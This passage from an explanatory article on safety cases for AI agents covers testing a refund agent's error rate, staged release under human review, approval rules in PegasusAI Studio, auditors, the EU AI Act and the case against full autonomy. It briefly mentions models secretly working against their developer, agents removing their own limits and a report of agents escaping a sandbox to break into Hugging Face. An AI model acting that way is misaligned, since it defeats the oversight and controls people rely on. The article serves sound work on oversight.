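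If a judgement takes three minutes, 3,000 of them take 150 hours, or about a month's work for one person. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the auditors notice every mistake. If they catch only a share d of the mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate after n cases with no detected mistakes is about 3/(nd). With a catch rate of 60%, 3,000 such cases would support a bound of only about one error in 600, and the shop would need 5,000 to support a bound of one in 1,000. It can estimate d by planting mistakes among the cases.

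A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that errs once in 2,000 decisions has half the error rate the claim allows, but it has about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. An agent that errs once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The shop could instead plan for 4,740 cases and allow one mistake. This test is equally strict for an agent that errs once in 1,000, but an agent that errs once in 10,000 passes it 92% of the time.

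The shop should choose its plan before it starts testing. Suppose it aims for 3,000 clean cases but extends the test to 4,740 if one goes wrong. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases then has two chances to pass, and does so about 7.6% of the time, compared with 5% under either plan alone. Each further extension raises that chance a little more.

### Why the shop needs both cases

| | Bounded autonomy | Demonstrated reliability |
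| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The agent can't pay out more than $10,000 a day | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong |
| Cases to test | The worst that anyone can devise | Ordinary ones, drawn at random |
| Main evidence | Failed attempts to break or get around the limits | About 3,000 correct decisions, independently judged |
| What counts against it | A single payment beyond the limits | More mistakes than the plan allows |
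| When to retest | After changes to the payment system, permissions or model | After changes to the model, instructions, tools, refund policy or kinds of request |

An agent that pays every request could stay within its limits every day and still cost the shop $3.65 million a year. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make about 73 mistakes a year, any of which could cost a huge sum if there were no limit. With both the limits and that error rate, mistaken payouts would average at most $3,650 a year.

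That figure applies to ordinary requests. If a fraudster finds a message that works every time, the measured error rate no longer applies, and only the limits hold the loss to $10,000 a day.

Limits can also make it affordable to collect the reliability data. Suppose the agent gets 2% of 3,000 live decisions wrong. With a $50 limit, those 60 mistakes cost at most $3,000 in wrong payments. If auditors check each day's decisions before the agent starts work the next morning, even an agent that pays everyone loses at most one day's $10,000 before they stop it. Without a limit, the shop might reasonably decide not to risk the trial.

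The data would apply only to refunds of up to $50. Larger requests may involve different products, longer arguments with customers and more determined fraudsters. If the shop wants to raise the limit to $200, it needs a new sample of requests between $50 and $200.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Companies can collect this evidence gradually, giving the agent more freedom as it accumulates. A plan for the refund agent might look like this, assuming that it handles all 200 requests a day:

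| Stage | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running | Clerks decide, and the shop records what the agent would have done | 600 cases without a mistake (3 days) |
| Full review | The agent proposes, and a clerk approves or corrects each decision | At most one wrong proposal in 4,740 (24 days) |
| Sampled review | Clerks check a random 50 decisions a day before payment, and the other 150 take effect unchecked | 60 days without triggering a stop |
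| Unattended work | The agent decides, and auditors check 50 random decisions a day afterwards | None; the audits continue |

Shadow running can't harm customers, and it shows how often the clerks themselves are wrong. But the agent never receives replies to the questions it would have asked, and because no payments are made, shadow running can't show whether the agent would accidentally pay someone twice. Full review exposes those problems while a clerk can still prevent them. The shop should have someone else judge a sample of the proposals, because clerks who see the agent's answer first may simply agree with it.

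Unattended operation begins in the third stage, since nobody checks three-quarters of the decisions before they take effect. Utah's prescription pilot takes a similar step in its second phase. The shop could add the agent's least confident decisions to the sample, as READY sends such cases to a person. It would still need the randomly chosen ones, because otherwise nobody would check for mistakes the agent was confident about.

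The shop also has to set the conditions for stopping the agent beforehand. Any payment beyond the limits should stop it at once. For ordinary mistakes, the shop might stop it after four mistakes in any block of 1,000 checked decisions. An agent that errs once in 1,000 decisions would trigger that rule in only about 2% of blocks, while one that errs once in 100 would trigger it in 99%. With 50 checks a day, the less accurate agent would reach four mistakes after about eight days on average. In that time, about 12 other mistakes would take effect, costing at most $600 in wrong payments.

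When the model changes, the agent should go back to shadow running. The shop can first replay the old requests, which is quick because the auditors have already established the right answers. A new model that fails many of them isn't ready, and one that passes still needs fresh cases, because the old records don't include customers' answers to questions the old agent never asked, and the developers may have used the old requests to improve the new agent. The shop has to know when the model changes, so it should require its vendor to give notice or to let the shop keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

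### Approval rules in PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with rules of this kind. The system lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes that the user applies. At "approve", the default, it makes changes itself but needs permission for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but the developers haven't moved any class of action to that level.

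The default rules depend on what an action can affect. The agent can read logs freely and edit files inside the user's project without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own settings there could loosen its permissions. It also has to ask before submitting any job to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The agent runs under the user's identity and has no access that the user lacks, so the computing centre can trace the agent's jobs and apply its existing limits.

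In one case, the agent was helping reconstruct the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs failed because software packages were missing. The agent found the cause and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs, less than an hour after the first failure.

Thareja and colleagues keep the approval step despite this success. They write that "autonomy must follow evidence", and that letting an agent resubmit repaired work by itself would require evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. To collect this evidence, the software records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had no such feedback to report yet. Most users so far have been the system's developers and their collaborators, and the team chose its own case studies.

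The planned records will be useful but incomplete. A user may say that a suggestion worked because the computation finished, even if its scientific result is wrong. The software asks for feedback only after a repeat run has finished, so it never asks users who don't rerun the computation. To decide whether approval is still necessary, the team would also need to know how often users reject or change a proposed resubmission, and whether they were right to do so.

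An agent also needs a way to detect failures that produce no error message. In one test of PegasusAI Studio, a step that normally takes seconds occupied a machine for 40 minutes while the status page showed no failure. The software now flags a step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. The shop could set a similar alarm for a refund conversation that runs unusually long or a customer who receives several refunds in a short time.

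### Who checks the case

A company that wants to stop paying for supervision has a reason to accept a weak case, and the vendor has a reason to write one. An independent auditor can help if the company gives it enough access and doesn't control what it reports.

AI developers have started to negotiate these terms for their own models. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, with exceptions such as the design of its models. After an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's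 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It has divided the question into four claims. Two of these are that the models haven't attempted this during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These are good terms for a shop to copy when hiring an auditor, although the assessments cover OpenAI's models, not its customers' agents.

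The law may also require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it may allow some unattended work if people can monitor the system and intervene.

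As of December 2026, this duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be.

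Insurers have a financial interest in the quality of the case, because they pay when a covered system fails. Some would prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so many wouldn't have paid for mistaken refunds anyway. The shop needs to check whether any of its policies cover an agent's financial mistakes, and whether they require a person to review its decisions. If one does require review, the shop could lose that coverage by removing the clerks. Even a policy that doesn't require review isn't evidence that the agent works, since an insurer can profit from covering an unreliable agent if the premium is high enough.

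### Can a safety case be impartial?

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that setting out to argue that a system is safe encourages motivated reasoning over an objective assessment of the risk, so people may overlook reasons to think the system is unsafe.

This has happened with fatal results. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became largely a paperwork exercise. A company whose agent has run for six months without a complaint could easily make the same mistake.

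A company can reduce the bias by paying someone to write the case against the agent. That person might notice that all 3,000 test requests came from October, or that nobody tried to break the limits while the counter was down. The company should also record every test it ran, including the failures, and state in advance what result would change its mind. These steps help little if the person who decides on the release ignores the critic, which is a good reason to give the critic a veto.

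Skipping the safety case wouldn't remove the bias, because the company would still make the same decision without writing down its reasons. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them led him to the problem of failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. A safety case that honestly addressed this problem might conclude that the agent isn't ready to run unsupervised.

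### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because the risks to people increase as users give up control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the position paper on human review, which proposes better ways to supervise agents.

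The paper's scale has five levels. At the first, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses which part of a program runs; at the third, which tools to use; and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The refund agent would be at the fourth level even if it worked unattended, because it can use only the tools the shop gives it. A coding agent that asks permission before every command would be at the fifth, although a person supervises everything it does. The scale therefore measures how much of the program the model controls, and the paper's conclusion doesn't rule out every unattended agent.

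Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a review of products and research that considers how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, consistency and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. But errors can build on one another over several steps, and an attacker who hijacks an agent with more freedom can do more damage. The review gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure the risk or show that the risk outweighs the benefits in every use. For a capped refund agent, the risk probably doesn't outweigh the benefits.

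The argument is much stronger for agents with a fixed task and limited abilities than for an agent that can write and run any code. Such an agent may be able to remove the limits that a case for bounded autonomy depends on, and it has no fixed task from which to draw 3,000 representative cases. If its failures could kill people, the acceptable failure rate might be too low to demonstrate by testing. Nobody has enough evidence to make a convincing safety case for such an agent.

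That is a sufficient reason not to deploy one, but Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing them as well. Even studying such an agent in an isolated environment might not be safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had assumed would contain them and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues all worked when they wrote the paper.
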